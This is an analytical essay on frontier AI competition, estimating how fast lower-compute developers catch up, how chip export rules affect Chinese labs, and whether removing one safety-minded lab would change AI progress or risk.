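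Suppose the leader spends $1 billion on each model, a follower spends $100 million, and the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls to a third each year. The leader's current level will cost $333 million after one year and $111 million after two, so the follower can afford it early in the third year. By then the leader's $1 billion buys what would have cost over $9 billion at the start. The follower stays about two years behind, even if the leader keeps no secrets.

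The leader loses this advantage when performance reaches a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. After that, extra spending improved accuracy very little, while the cost of reaching 99% kept falling. A ceiling can also be practical, as when a cheap model already catches most of the harmful phrases a content filter is meant to block, so a better model is hardly worth paying for. Even then, the leader may keep its customers because switching is a nuisance. In a contest such as financial trading, a tiny advantage can also still be worth a lot.

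General AI capability shows no sign of reaching a limit yet. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has risen at a steady rate since September 2024. But performance on particular tasks does have a limit, and small developers can catch up completely on those tasks.

### How long a tenfold handicap lasts

If efficiency improves by a factor of *g* each year, a developer with *k* times less compute than the leader reaches today's frontier level after

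*T* = ln *k* / ln *g*

years. For a developer with a tenth of the leader's compute, the answer depends on *g*, and the evidence supports very different values.

Pilz and colleagues report that in 2022 the company Mosaic claimed to match OpenAI's GPT-3 for a tenth of its 2020 cost. By that claim, the cost fell by a factor of about 3.2 a year. The ImageNet costs fell a little faster, by a factor of about 3.8 a year.

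The figure appears higher for newer language models. In Epoch AI's list of model scores, GPT-4 scored 125.8 on the ECI and used an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP of training compute. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 131.0 21 months later with 9.3 × 10²³ FLOP, about a twenty-third as much. That is a sixfold reduction in compute per year. But this compares only two models, and small models often do better on benchmarks than on other work.

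The highest figure, a 60-fold improvement in efficiency a year, is inferred from how far followers lag. Followers with a tenth of the compute are only six to eight months behind. If efficiency alone explained this, it would have to improve 32- to 100-fold a year, and 60 is near the middle of that range.

| Yearly gain, *g* | Basis | Time to reach today's frontier with a tenth of the compute |
|---|---|---|
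| 3 | cost of matching GPT-3 | 25 months |
| 6 | compute needed to match GPT-4 | 15 months |
| 60 | value that the observed lag would require | 7 months |

Efficiency probably doesn't improve sixtyfold a year, because the formula omits two things that help followers. Their compute grows, and they can train on their rivals' outputs. Let *h* be the yearly growth in the follower's compute and *s* the factor by which distillation reduces the compute it needs. Then

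*T* = ln(*k* / *s*) / ln(*g* · *h*)

DeepSeek used 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train V3 in December 2024 and an estimated 9.7 × 10²⁴ for V4 Pro sixteen months later, so its training compute grew by a factor of about 2.25 a year. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute would reach today's frontier in just under six months if its compute grew at that rate, distillation reduced the compute it needed fourfold, and *g* were only 3. Without distillation it would take over 14 months, and with distillation but no growth in compute it would take 10.

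A formula with this many adjustable numbers can fit almost any lag, so the agreement is weak evidence that the numbers are right. The formula still shows that a short lag is compatible with fairly slow progress in efficiency. It also suggests that much of followers' speed comes from using more chips and rivals' outputs, and that governments and competitors can restrict both.

Pilz and colleagues also expected leaders to benefit from raising their spending faster than anyone else. GPT-3 cost about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million three years later. Such growth moves the frontier further from followers, though it doesn't delay them in reaching today's level. They also expected leaders to benefit from keeping their best algorithms to themselves. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and training in 2019 but published almost nothing comparable about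 GPT-4. DeepSeek's papers have since reversed some of this secrecy.

### Can ingenuity replace compute?

According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, and OpenAI outspent them by even more. The comparison leaves out Alibaba and ByteDance, which are far bigger companies.

A technique narrows a tenfold gap only if it helps the poorer developer more than the richer one. Epoch AI thinks that neither copying nor distillation is likely to close the gap, which leaves inventing new techniques. A small developer that is short of compute has reason to try risky designs that might save a lot of it, and it loses less if one fails than a company whose training runs are many times larger. DeepSeek was in this position when it developed GRPO and its memory-saving techniques.

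But richer developers also have advantages in research. They can run more experiments and outbid competitors for staff. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as those at DeepSeek, after adjusting for living costs. Some inventions, including the transformer, the design behind nearly all modern language models, also save more compute the larger the model. OpenAI and Google developed modern language models based on the transformer, the scaling laws that relate compute to performance, and reasoning models. Epoch AI concludes that developers with a tenth of the compute probably cannot compete at the frontier, although it calls its evidence limited and does not rule out a breakthrough.

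The best counterexample is from early 2025. xAI's Grok 3 took an estimated 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train and scored 139.1 on the ECI. DeepSeek's R1, released a month earlier, scored 139.7 with a hundredth of the compute. R1 had learned to reason step by step, and the version of Grok 3 that scored 139.1 had not. A new method can therefore briefly outweigh a hundredfold difference in compute. xAI then adopted reasoning as well, and its next model scored 147.1 that July.

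A follower that relies on better methods has to keep finding them, and measured rates of progress show little sign that followers are doing so. In July 2026, scaling01 estimated that Moonshot was improving by 13.8 ECI points a year, Zhipu by 16.2 and OpenAI by 14.3. Anthropic was improving by 18.1, or by 25 if an estimated score for Mythos Preview is included. Each trend is based on only a few models. On these figures, Zhipu was slowly catching up with OpenAI, but none of the three was catching up with Anthropic.

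scaling01 also estimated how long followers will take to reach the leaders' present level. Kimi K3's lag was about five months, but both Moonshot and Zhipu would need nearly nine months to match Mythos Preview, counting from its release, because Mythos was a big jump. The usual lag can therefore make the current frontier seem closer than it is.

### Sunk costs and rented chips

Renting chips lowers an AI developer's sunk costs, as leasing aircraft does for an airline, but the developer still cannot recover what it spends on experiments or disappointing models.

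Even the leading developers train large models that fall short of the frontier. OpenAI used an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train GPT-4.5, released in February 2025. That much compute would have cost about $640 million at the price per operation that DeepSeek reported for V3. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, five points below OpenAI's o1 from two months earlier. Meta reportedly discussed abandoning Behemoth, the largest model in its Llama 4 series. Companies of this size can afford another attempt, but a start-up that had raised enough for one large training run could not.

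Chinese developers have also relied on rented chips because US export rules keep Nvidia's best chips out of China. For years Chinese companies could legally use those chips in data centres elsewhere, until the US Commerce Department restricted this on 19 November 2026. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, even if they rent through an intermediary. It can also apply to chips already installed in data centres.

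The rule requires a licence above a threshold equivalent to about 750 Nvidia H100 chips, according to a Reuters report in The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*. DeepSeek's V3 took 2.788 million chip-hours on the similar H800, so 750 chips would need about five months to repeat its final training. They would need about fifteen months for V4 Pro. A developer below the threshold could still adapt existing models, but would struggle to train a large new model before that model was out of date.

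Zhipu's next flagship, GLM-5.5, was due in November but did not appear. One of Reuters' anonymous sources blamed this partly on better safeguards against distillation, and said the new rule could delay the model until the first quarter of 2027 or later. The rule took effect too late in November to explain much of the original delay. Zhipu instead released GLM-5.4, a smaller model that it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

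Moonshot has more to lose because it rents most of its training compute and prefers foreign suppliers. It has released a major model about every six months, and it expects that interval to grow to a year or longer if it loses all foreign compute. This would lengthen its average lag even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. A developer that is five months behind on each release day is eight months behind on average if it releases every six months, and eleven months behind if it releases once a year.

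These forecasts may prove too pessimistic. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres already renting chips to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get permission, and that officials will judge each request separately. Paul Triolo, of the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that the effect would vary by company. He said Moonshot and Alibaba depend more on foreign data centres, while Zhipu and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to train on Chinese chips.

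Training models on Huawei's chips has been difficult so far. Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) reports that DeepSeek postponed a model after failing to train it on Huawei's chips. Tom's Hardware lists Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT at 2 quadrillion low-precision operations a second, compared with 35 to 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin R200. Huawei would have to supply many more chips to make up the difference, and developers would have to keep them working together reliably for months.

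The number of contenders therefore depends partly on governments. The rule that shuts out Moonshot has also left data centres elsewhere in Asia with spare capacity, according to Tom's Hardware. An entrant from another country might be able to rent that capacity.

### Who has held the lead

GPT-4 led the ECI for 352 days after its release in March 2023. By June 2026, 17 more models had taken the top place, and the median model kept it for about seven weeks. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* describes this as the lead changing hands 17 times, which makes the market sound fiercely contested.

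But Epoch AI's figure counts models, and many of them took the lead from a model by the same company. OpenAI's o1 replaced o1-mini, for example, and GPT-5 replaced o3-pro. Only three companies ever led: OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The lead passed between companies eight times, going by scores and release dates. Anthropic took it in February and June 2024, Google DeepMind took it in March and November 2025, and OpenAI regained it each time. Over those 39 months, OpenAI led for about 34 months, Anthropic for four months and Google DeepMind for six weeks.

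The scores are too uncertain for an exact record of who led when. In June 2026 ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by a point, but Epoch's later figures put it 0.3 points behind. The list also covers only released models, so it omits Mythos Preview, which might have given Anthropic the lead in April.

Later rankings include the same companies and one more. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Anthropic first, OpenAI second and Meta third on its own index.

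Anthropic's rise is the best evidence that a newcomer can take the lead. The company was two years old when it released Claude 2 in July 2023, and the model was 6.5 points behind GPT-4. Anthropic took the lead less than eight months later. Kimi K2.6 was also 6.5 points behind the leader when it came out in April 2026, so the size of that gap does not rule out its developer taking the lead.

But the frontier did not rise while Anthropic was catching up. GPT-4 was still in first place when Claude 3 Opus overtook it, so Anthropic had to gain only 6.5 points. At the current rate of 14 points a year, the frontier would rise by about nine points in the same time, and a follower starting equally far behind would have to gain more than 15.

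### Well-funded entrants

Several other companies have spent a lot of money trying to reach the frontier. The table compares some of their models with the leading model on the day each was announced. Epoch AI recalculates its scores from time to time, so a few differ slightly from those given earlier.

| Model | Announced | Training compute (FLOP) | ECI | Leading model | Points behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
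| Meta, Llama 2 70B | July 2023 | 8.1 × 10²³ | 113.2 | GPT-4 | 12.6 |
| Mistral Large | February 2024 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 120.9 | GPT-4 | 5.0 |
| Meta, Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.0 |
| Mistral Large 2 | July 2024 | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 127.5 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.5 |
| xAI, Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 139.1 | o1 | 3.7 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 133.0 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 11.9 |
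| Mistral Medium 3 | May 2025 | unknown | 135.3 | o3 | 11.8 |
| xAI, Grok 4.20 | February 2026 | unknown | 154.3 | GPT-5.3 Codex | 1.6 |
| Meta, Muse Spark | April 2026 | unknown | 154.6 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 3.3 |
| xAI, Grok 4.3 Beta | April 2026 | unknown | 148.9 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 9.0 |

Mistral, a French company, started in 2023 and was within 2.5 points of the lead by July 2024. Its Mistral Large 2 model used about as much compute as GPT-4, which would cost roughly $35 million at DeepSeek's price per operation. By May 2025, the company was almost twelve points behind. The leaders had moved on to reasoning models, and Mistral Medium 3 scored slightly below o1-preview, which was eight months older.

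xAI also started in 2023 and relied on sheer scale. Grok 4, from July 2025, took an estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, over seven times the estimate for GPT-5. At DeepSeek's price that would be about $850 million. The estimates for both models are speculative, but xAI clearly spent heavily. Grok 4 matched OpenAI's o3, which was twelve weeks old, and fell short of o3-pro. In February 2026 Grok 4.20 came within 1.6 points of the lead, though its score is unusually uncertain. Grok 4.3 Beta was nine points behind two months later. So xAI could reach the neighbourhood of the frontier within three years of starting, but it had trouble staying there.

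From the beginning, Meta had a large research staff and far more money than a start-up. It almost caught up with the leader in July 2024, fell twelve points behind with Llama 4, and then recovered with Muse Spark after an expensive hiring campaign.

Newer laboratories have yet to come this close. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded in 2025, released the open-weight model Inkling 2 Mini in November 2026. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave it 20 points on its Intelligence Index, compared with 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. Inkling 2 Mini is deliberately small and did well for its size, so its score doesn't indicate how well a large model from the company would perform, but the release shows that a young laboratory can find a place in the market without trying to lead it.

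### Many followers and few contenders

The four meanings of catching up give very different counts. Many developers can match an earlier frontier. By June 2026, at least eleven had matched GPT-4's score at release. Eight, including OpenAI, had matched GPT-5's score, which was then ten months old, and DeepSeek had missed it by 0.3 points.

Reaching the current frontier is much harder. In the first half of 2026, five companies released a model within 3.5 points of the leader at the time: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and Meta. That cut-off is somewhat arbitrary, but there is a clear gap between these companies and the next closest, Moonshot, which was just over six points behind. All five had enormous budgets, and none had to worry about export controls.

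Only three of the five developers have taken the lead on the ECI. Meta or xAI might still do so, since both have been close enough for one very good model to put them ahead, and which company has the best model in a given month depends partly on chance. But two or three years of heavy spending have not guaranteed a developer the lead.

Developers can win customers more easily than they can take the lead. Epoch AI notes that Chinese models are among the most popular on OpenRouter, a service that offers many companies' models, although most people who use Claude probably get it elsewhere.

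Premise 2 is therefore true of old capability levels and much of the market for cheaper models. But judging by the record, only about five developers can contest the lead, and a sixth would need either comparable compute or a breakthrough that the others took a long time to copy.

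## Whether followers would advance without a leader

Even if about five developers can contest the lead, losing one of them could still matter. Premise 3 is that if a lab had never existed, another developer would soon have taken its place. People usually support this by pointing to how quickly followers catch up. But the premise depends on what the others would have done without the leader, and every published lag was measured while the leader was selling its models, publishing some of its methods and proving that they worked.

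### A worked example with three labs

Suppose Lab A reaches a new capability at month 0. Lab B, working independently, reaches it at month 2. Lab C copies Lab A and reaches it at month 4, but would have needed until month 10 if it had worked alone.

| Labs that exist | First to reach the capability | Month | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B and C | A | 0 | none |
| B and C | B | 2 | 2 months |
| A and C | A | 0 | none |
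| C only | C | 10 | 10 months |

C's observed lag behind A is four months, which matches none of the delays from removing A, B or both. Removing A delays the capability by two months, removing B doesn't delay it, and removing both delays it by ten months. B's two-month lag does equal the delay from removing A, but only because B worked independently. If B had also been copying A, and would have needed nine months alone, it could still have arrived at month 2. The observed lags would be the same, but removing A would delay the capability by nine months.

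The labs' individual effects also add up to less than their joint effect. A's staff can truthfully say that their lab brings the capability forward by only two months, and B's staff can say that theirs makes no difference, but together the two labs bring it forward by ten months.

More generally, let *aᵢ* be the month in which lab *i* would reach the capability without help from any other lab, and number the labs so that *a₁* ≤ *a₂* ≤ *a₃* and so on. Removing lab 1 then costs *a₂* − *a₁*, removing any other single lab costs nothing, and removing the first *k* labs together costs

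*aₖ₊₁* − *a₁*

The dates at which labs arrive by copying do not appear in this formula, although published lags mostly consist of such dates.

The example keeps B's date fixed, which is a big simplification. Without A, B might take longer because it faces less pressure or doubts that the method works. Or it might be faster because it can hire the people who would have worked at A.

Labs also build on each other's discoveries. Suppose progress consists of ten advances in a row, each taking two months, with A finding five and B the other five. If B would need three months to make each of A's advances itself, all ten would take 25 months without A instead of 20. The delay would keep growing for as long as the two labs would otherwise have kept learning from each other.

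### Removing one company from the record

We can do a crude version of this exercise with Epoch AI's record of which company had the leading public model. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus. If we remove OpenAI and keep every other company's release dates, the first model at GPT-4's level arrives almost a year later than GPT-4 did. If we also remove Anthropic, it arrives by July 2024 at the latest, about 16 months after GPT-4, when Meta released Llama 3.1 405B, which scored higher than GPT-4.

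Removing Anthropic alone makes much less difference. It led for only about four months in total, so no level on the index would have arrived more than four months late, and most would have arrived on the same day. Unreleased models such as Claude Mythos Preview could change this somewhat.

The weakness of the exercise is that removing one company would have changed the other companies' dates. Meta and Anthropic both knew that GPT-4 was possible, and Anthropic's founders had learned much of what they knew at OpenAI, so the estimated delays from removing OpenAI are probably too short. The estimated delay from removing Anthropic could be too long or too short, because competition from Anthropic may have sped OpenAI up, while its founding took some very good researchers from OpenAI.

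### Evidence that followers depend on leaders

Most of the evidence about dependence concerns Chinese developers. The Hindustan Times reports that some experts compare them to a water-skier behind an American speedboat, who may at times go faster than the boat but never overtakes it. On this view, Chinese developers would slow down if American ones did.

ChinaTalk prefers to compare them to a cyclist who rides close behind another to avoid the wind. A cyclist who loses the rider in front slows down but keeps going, whereas a water-skier who loses the boat sinks. In the example, C would need ten months alone if the cyclist comparison is right, and would never arrive if the water-skier comparison is right.

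ChinaTalk chose the cyclist analogy because followers benefit from much more than distillation. They can use efficiency improvements a leader has already tested. Suppliers sell leading labs the newest datasets and practice environments for reinforcement learning, and often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply some months later. Ideas also spread through blog posts, parties and spies. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate such "US-derived" capabilities from those that come from China's own compute, talent and data. They think the more important question is what the gap would be if American developers slowed down.

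Several estimates suggest that Chinese developers would be further behind without some of this help. Saif Khan starts from a lag of three to six months and thinks it could almost double without distillation, which implies a lag of nearly six to 12 months. ChinaTalk puts the current lag at six to seven months and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 if Chinese developers could not follow American ones so quickly. Anthropic, which campaigns for tighter rules, says that acting against both distillation and evasion of export controls might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months.

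ChinaTalk relies on a calculation by the think tank IFP. IFP assumes the leading American labs have about 16 times as much compute as the Chinese labs, and estimates from past progress that this should give them a lead of about 13 months. It then uses evidence such as the experiments with models distilled from R1 to estimate that distillation shortens that lead by about six and a half months.

This result is sensitive to the compute gap. The formula for overcoming a compute handicap, ln *k* / ln *g*, gives a lead of 13 months for a 16-fold advantage if *g*, here the yearly growth in effective compute (compute adjusted for better algorithms), is about 13. The tenfold advantage that Epoch AI has used gives a lead of about 11 months. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, puts the advantage of one leading American lab over a Chinese counterpart at about 3.5-fold, which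 gives a lead of six months. Chinese developers are already about that far behind, so if this figure is right, distillation would not be needed to explain why they aren't further behind. Comparisons between single labs seem more relevant to who trains the best model, but companies also use their compute to serve customers, and outsiders don't know exactly how they divide it.

Even if the estimates are right, they assume a leader, because they measure how far Chinese developers are behind a frontier that American labs keep moving. IFP's calculation assumes that Chinese developers lack only compute and that their algorithms are as good as anyone's. But some of the most important algorithms, including the transformer and large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning, came from Google and OpenAI. A developer that cannot distil Claude still knows that a model like Claude is possible and roughly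 how to train one. Without any leader, it would have to find that out for itself.

Parrack also estimates how compute affects the speed of discovery, which is closer to what premise 3 requires. If both labs have equally capable AI to help them, 3.5 times as much compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast. The speedup is less than 3.5 times because researchers cannot do everything in parallel. At that rate, an advance that takes an American lab six months would take a Chinese one more than eleven. Unaided followers would move at about half the leaders' speed, like ChinaTalk's cyclist. But this estimate counts only compute, and a follower might be slower still if it lacked experience in finding new methods.

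### Following by necessity and by choice

Zhang Yiming's ban on distilling other companies' models at ByteDance is an imperfect test of how much the company depends on them. He admitted that ByteDance was falling behind because of the ban. But according to AI Under Heaven, a newsletter on Chinese AI, the company had already banned distilling closed models in 2023, so the new rule may have changed less than it seemed. The Information also reported a different motive for the ban, which was to avoid angering the White House. And ByteDance gave up only one benefit of having a leader to follow, since it could still read American papers and see which American products succeeded.

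In July 2024, before DeepSeek became famous, its founder Liang Wenfeng told the Chinese outlet Waves that China would "forever be a follower" unless it closed the gap between originality and imitation. Zhipu's Tang Jie has similarly complained that Chinese breakthroughs have optimised AI models without developing the principles behind them.

DeepSeek may even have chosen to work on language models because of OpenAI. An anonymous source told AI Under Heaven that the company was looking for something worthwhile to do in 2022 and had considered nuclear fusion, air taxis and chip design. The source said Liang bet on language models because of ChatGPT, and thought DeepSeek would otherwise be working on self-driving cars by now. This is a single account of one company, but if it is right, removing OpenAI would have had a larger effect than any estimate based on compute, because DeepSeek would not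 have been trying to build language models at all.

But a developer that copies may be able to work alone. Copying is cheaper, and it lets somebody else take the risk that an idea fails. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some Chinese labs had distilled Claude "just to be fast". *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026), a blog post by a developer at the AI company Zyphra, says that Zyphra also distils other models, because hiring human experts to write training data is slow, expensive and annoying. The post argues that China has plenty of experts who could write such data if developers needed it. In the example, C has no reason to find out whether it would need ten months alone as long as it can get there in four by copying.

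### Original work in China

The same post expresses doubt that distilled data accounts for the largest improvements in capability. It argues that the data mostly gives a model a starting point, and that the big gains come from reinforcement learning afterwards. Nathan Lambert of Interconnects also doubts that distillation is crucial to Chinese models' later training, since their developers must still run their own reinforcement learning. He thinks the developers' published research shows they have excellent systems for this, despite their shortage of chips.

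Lambert also argues that a distilled model can surpass its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet model was once better than Opus, its largest, and he attributes much of this to good distillation from internal versions of Opus. However, Anthropic could use its own best models freely, which an outside distiller cannot do.

Much original Chinese research aims to get more out of scarce chips. In written testimony to a US House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan said efficiency was much more central to research in Chinese labs than in American ones, largely out of necessity. His example was Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, which is cheaper to run because it works with 4-bit numbers.

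Some of this work has helped American developers. Sequoia Capital's *America’s Open-Model Paradox* reports that Thinking Machines Lab trained the base of its Inkling model independently, then used text from Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 to start the next stage of training. The Stanford Review's *We Trained China’s AI Researchers*, an article by students, quotes an unnamed researcher at a leading lab who said that many exciting new papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback were coming from China. Both are minor evidence that knowledge does not travel in only one direction.

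Global Times' *Calling China-US AI competition ‘water-skiing’ is mere self-deception* makes the political version of this case. The newspaper, which the Chinese Communist Party controls, argues that innovation now comes from several centres and complains that people dismiss real Chinese breakthroughs as theft. It asks why American companies don't lie down and sleep if China would then lose its momentum. The joke fails because an American company that stopped would lose to other American companies first. The complaint about breakthroughs is fairer, because Chinese developers have published a great deal that others use.

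None of this original work has yet produced a leading model. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has come from the United States, and that Chinese models have always been at least four months behind. Developers with this much talent would very likely have kept advancing without American leaders, but how fast is much less certain. Most of their original work made an existing kind of model cheaper, and they have little record of discovering a new kind first.

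### Losing one leader and losing all of them

Almost all of this evidence is about how Chinese developers depend on American ones as a group, so it bears on what would happen if A and B were removed together. A Chinese developer that could no longer use Claude could still learn from OpenAI's and Google's models, and Zhipu has reportedly made such a switch already. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) points out that once one Chinese developer has absorbed an American model's skills, others can distil them from the Chinese model. A capability can therefore spread widely as long as some developer reaches it first.

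The leading American labs, by contrast, have no more advanced model to distil, as the Hindustan Times observes, so they have to find the next improvement themselves. They also seem to find similar improvements at similar times. Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made large jumps in hacking ability in the same month, too close together for either company to have copied the other's finished model.

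Even so, their work is not fully independent. They read each other's papers, hire each other's staff and notice each other's successes. Some labs that released reasoning models soon after o1 might have taken much longer without it. But a rival that had already invested in similar research would probably need less outside help than one starting from scratch.

Removing one American leader would probably delay the frontier much less than removing all of them. A Chinese developer's six-month lag is very weak evidence about the length of either delay.

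### Karnofsky's withdrawal hypothetical

The same distinction matters in the debate about labs that safety-minded people founded or joined. In July 2025 Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Holden Karnofsky whether OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI would slow down at all if Anthropic dropped out. Karnofsky thought AI progress would slow somewhat, mostly because its researchers would no longer be working on capabilities. He expected Anthropic's rivals to be delighted, since they would have a better chance of winning and could more easily recruit people who want to be at the frontier.

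He then proposed a stronger hypothetical, in which everyone who shares his view that AI is extremely dangerous and his wish for the world to move much more slowly stayed away from AI companies and all capabilities work. Karnofsky expects that this would slow progress only slightly, because the remaining companies would take all the investment and much of the talent. The slowdown would come from losing the people who work on capabilities for the sake of safety. He would like slower progress, other things being equal, but thinks the withdrawal would be bad on balance.

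This is a better argument than the usual claim that one lab makes no difference, because it removes everyone with the same motive at once instead of adding up the small effects of single labs. It rests on his belief that many other companies do not want to slow down, either because they don't believe in the risks or because they accept them. If he is wrong, and some of those companies race only because Anthropic and others do, the slowdown could be much larger.

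Karnofsky works at Anthropic and is married to its president, a co-founder, so he has a large financial interest in the company. He also gave no figure for "slight". His hypothetical starts in 2025, when the money, the methods and the public's interest already existed, so we can't infer from it what would have happened if the same people had never entered the field.

### The early believers

Critics of the leading labs have focused on that earlier period. The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic took human-level AI seriously, and worried about its dangers, when the idea could embarrass a respectable researcher and attracted few investors. These critics argue that ordinary commercial motives would not have produced such a determined effort. One compared the labs with the Manhattan Project, which needed talent, money and a shared goal in one place. Around the end of 2023, the same critic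 thought that if all three labs closed, the business world might take a few decades longer to reach human-level AI.

An opponent in that discussion replied that inventions rarely depend on one inventor. Alexander Graham Bell, for example, only just beat a rival to the patent office with the telephone. In AI, the opponent argued, cheap parallel chips made the recent results possible, and as long as companies kept making more chips, someone would discover what to do with them.

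The history of chips explains why nobody could have trained GPT-4 in 2005, but not why somebody tried as soon as it became affordable. The telephone is also a poor comparison unless several groups were already trying to build the same thing. Some AI groups were doing so by 2021, when Google and DeepMind, then separate parts of Alphabet, were both training large language models.

The prediction of decades now looks much too long. Meta and xAI have come within a few points of the lead since 2023, and several Chinese developers are about half a year behind. But these companies made their largest efforts after ChatGPT had shown that language models could be popular. Their success is good evidence that others would have continued the work after that point, though it does little to show that they would have started it.

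### Investment and rivals

A new competitor may also attract money and effort that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. In 2023 one critic guessed that Anthropic had brought advanced AI three to five months closer, mainly by prompting OpenAI to release ChatGPT and GPT-4 earlier. The critic added that an extra leading company shows investors that competition is possible, which encourages more companies to enter.

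A defender of careful labs answered that releasing a product some months early doesn't bring the research forward by as many months, because well-funded companies would have kept working at nearly full speed in private. The defender added that earlier releases had made politicians pay attention sooner. Both sides were guessing, and no calculation supports the figure of three to five months. But the mechanism is real, and the three-lab example leaves it out. If A's presence makes B hurry, removing A delays progress by more than the two months by which B trailed.

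The defender also said they had worried more about this effect in mid-2022, before ChatGPT, than in 2023. That seems reasonable, since one more company can add a lot of excitement to a quiet field but very little to one that many companies are already trying to enter.

Some critics doubt that anyone would have taken Anthropic's place. Several of its founders had played a large part in the success of OpenAI's early GPT models. The critics argue that without these founders, OpenAI would probably have had no comparable rival, and Amazon would have had no similar company to invest in. Others ask why another company could not have hired the necessary staff, and cite xAI and Inflection AI, two start-ups of the same period. The critics reply that those start-ups might have raised so much money only because Anthropic had already intensified the race, although ChatGPT could have had the same effect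 without Anthropic.

The record of leading models partly supports the critics, since Google did not take the lead until about a year after Anthropic first did. But Meta came very close to the lead in July 2024, so even without Anthropic, OpenAI would probably have had a serious competitor by then, though not a lasting one. Without Anthropic, OpenAI would have faced less competition for a while, even if capabilities had arrived at nearly the same time.

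### In 2021 and in 2026

For 2021, premise 3 is plausible about capabilities but weak about Anthropic's position. OpenAI had already built GPT-3 and would have continued to larger models, perhaps with the help of the people who left to found Anthropic. Anthropic did not lead until early 2024, so its absence would probably have delayed the frontier by a few months at most. But no other group was obviously ready to found a second independent lab of the same quality, so a replacement might well have taken a year or more to appear.

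The premise is much less plausible if it covers all the early believers as a group. Without the people who founded DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, Google would still have had the transformer and many chips, but it might not have spent so much on ever larger language models. DeepSeek might be in a different industry. A delay of several years seems possible, though nobody has a good way to estimate it.

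By 2026 Karnofsky's view is more convincing. Five companies have released models close to the lead, and investors have committed very large sums to them. The median leading model has held first place for about seven weeks, which suggests that losing any one company would delay the frontier by weeks or a few months. The delay could be longer if that company's unreleased models were unusually far ahead.

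Other American labs would probably fill the gap before any Chinese lab did, judging by the November rankings that Tom's Hardware reported. If all the American leaders slowed down together, though, the evidence of dependence would apply in full, and Chinese developers would have fewer new models and proven methods to learn from. ChinaTalk supposes, for illustration, that following American developers saves Chinese ones about six months. If the leaders then held back each new model for an extra six months, the followers would lose roughly six months of fresh models, and the gap between them and the leaders might hardly change. The followers' arrival dates would therefore move with the leaders' release dates, the opposite of what premise 3 requires.

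The answer for 2026 could also become out of date quickly. Epoch AI expects that the companies with the most compute and the best models will increasingly use those models to speed up their own research. Researchers at Chinese labs told the Hindustan Times much the same, suggesting that AI that builds its own successors may need sophisticated infrastructure that distillers will not have. If one lab pulls away this way, its closest rivals will no longer be only two months behind, and removing that lab would delay progress at the frontier far more than it would now.

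## How contestability changes the slot and additive accounts

According to premise 4, one lab's presence at the frontier matters little, whether it takes a slot or adds a competitor. To test both cases with invented numbers, suppose that over five years a safety-motivated lab adds 6 units of risk and the rival it might displace would add 10, with both figures net of any good the developers do. If the lab takes the rival's place for all five years, its presence lowers risk by 4 units. If it displaces nobody, its presence raises risk by 6.

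A frontier position can be contestable because it is easy to take from somebody else or because it is easy to create a new one. These have very different effects, so contestability does not necessarily pull both numbers towards zero.

In the first kind, there is room for only a few leading developers, and outsiders often displace them. The safety-motivated lab holds its place for six months and then loses it to the rival. During that time it adds 0.6 units of risk where the rival would have added 1, so its net effect is −0.4 units. Premise 4 is about right here, since the lab reduces risk a little and then has no further effect.

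If anyone can enter, the lab's five-year presence delays the rival by just six months. The lab adds its 6 units and prevents only 1 of the rival's 10, so the net effect is +5, nearly as bad as the additive account's +6.

More generally, let *a* be the number of years for which the lab holds its position and *b* the number of years for which it keeps the rival out. If both developers add risk at a steady rate, the net change is

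(6/5) · *a* − (10/5) · *b* = 1.2*a* − 2*b*

| Assumption | *a* | *b* | Net change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slot account, stable positions | 5 | 5 | −4 |
| Slot account, positions easily lost | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.4 |
| Anyone can enter | 5 | 0.5 | +5 |
| Additive account | 5 | 0 | +6 |

Easy entry can turn the slot account into the additive one. On the slot account, a lab's whole benefit comes from keeping out somebody worse. If nobody can be kept out for long, that benefit disappears, but the risk from the lab itself remains. A defender of Anthropic therefore can't claim both that the company took a place a more reckless developer would have had and that anyone can get a place.

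With these numbers, a lab that stays for five years has to keep the rival out for three of them to break even. Someone unsure whether slots are stable (−4) or entry is free (+5) would need to put at least 56% probability on stable slots before expecting the lab to reduce risk.

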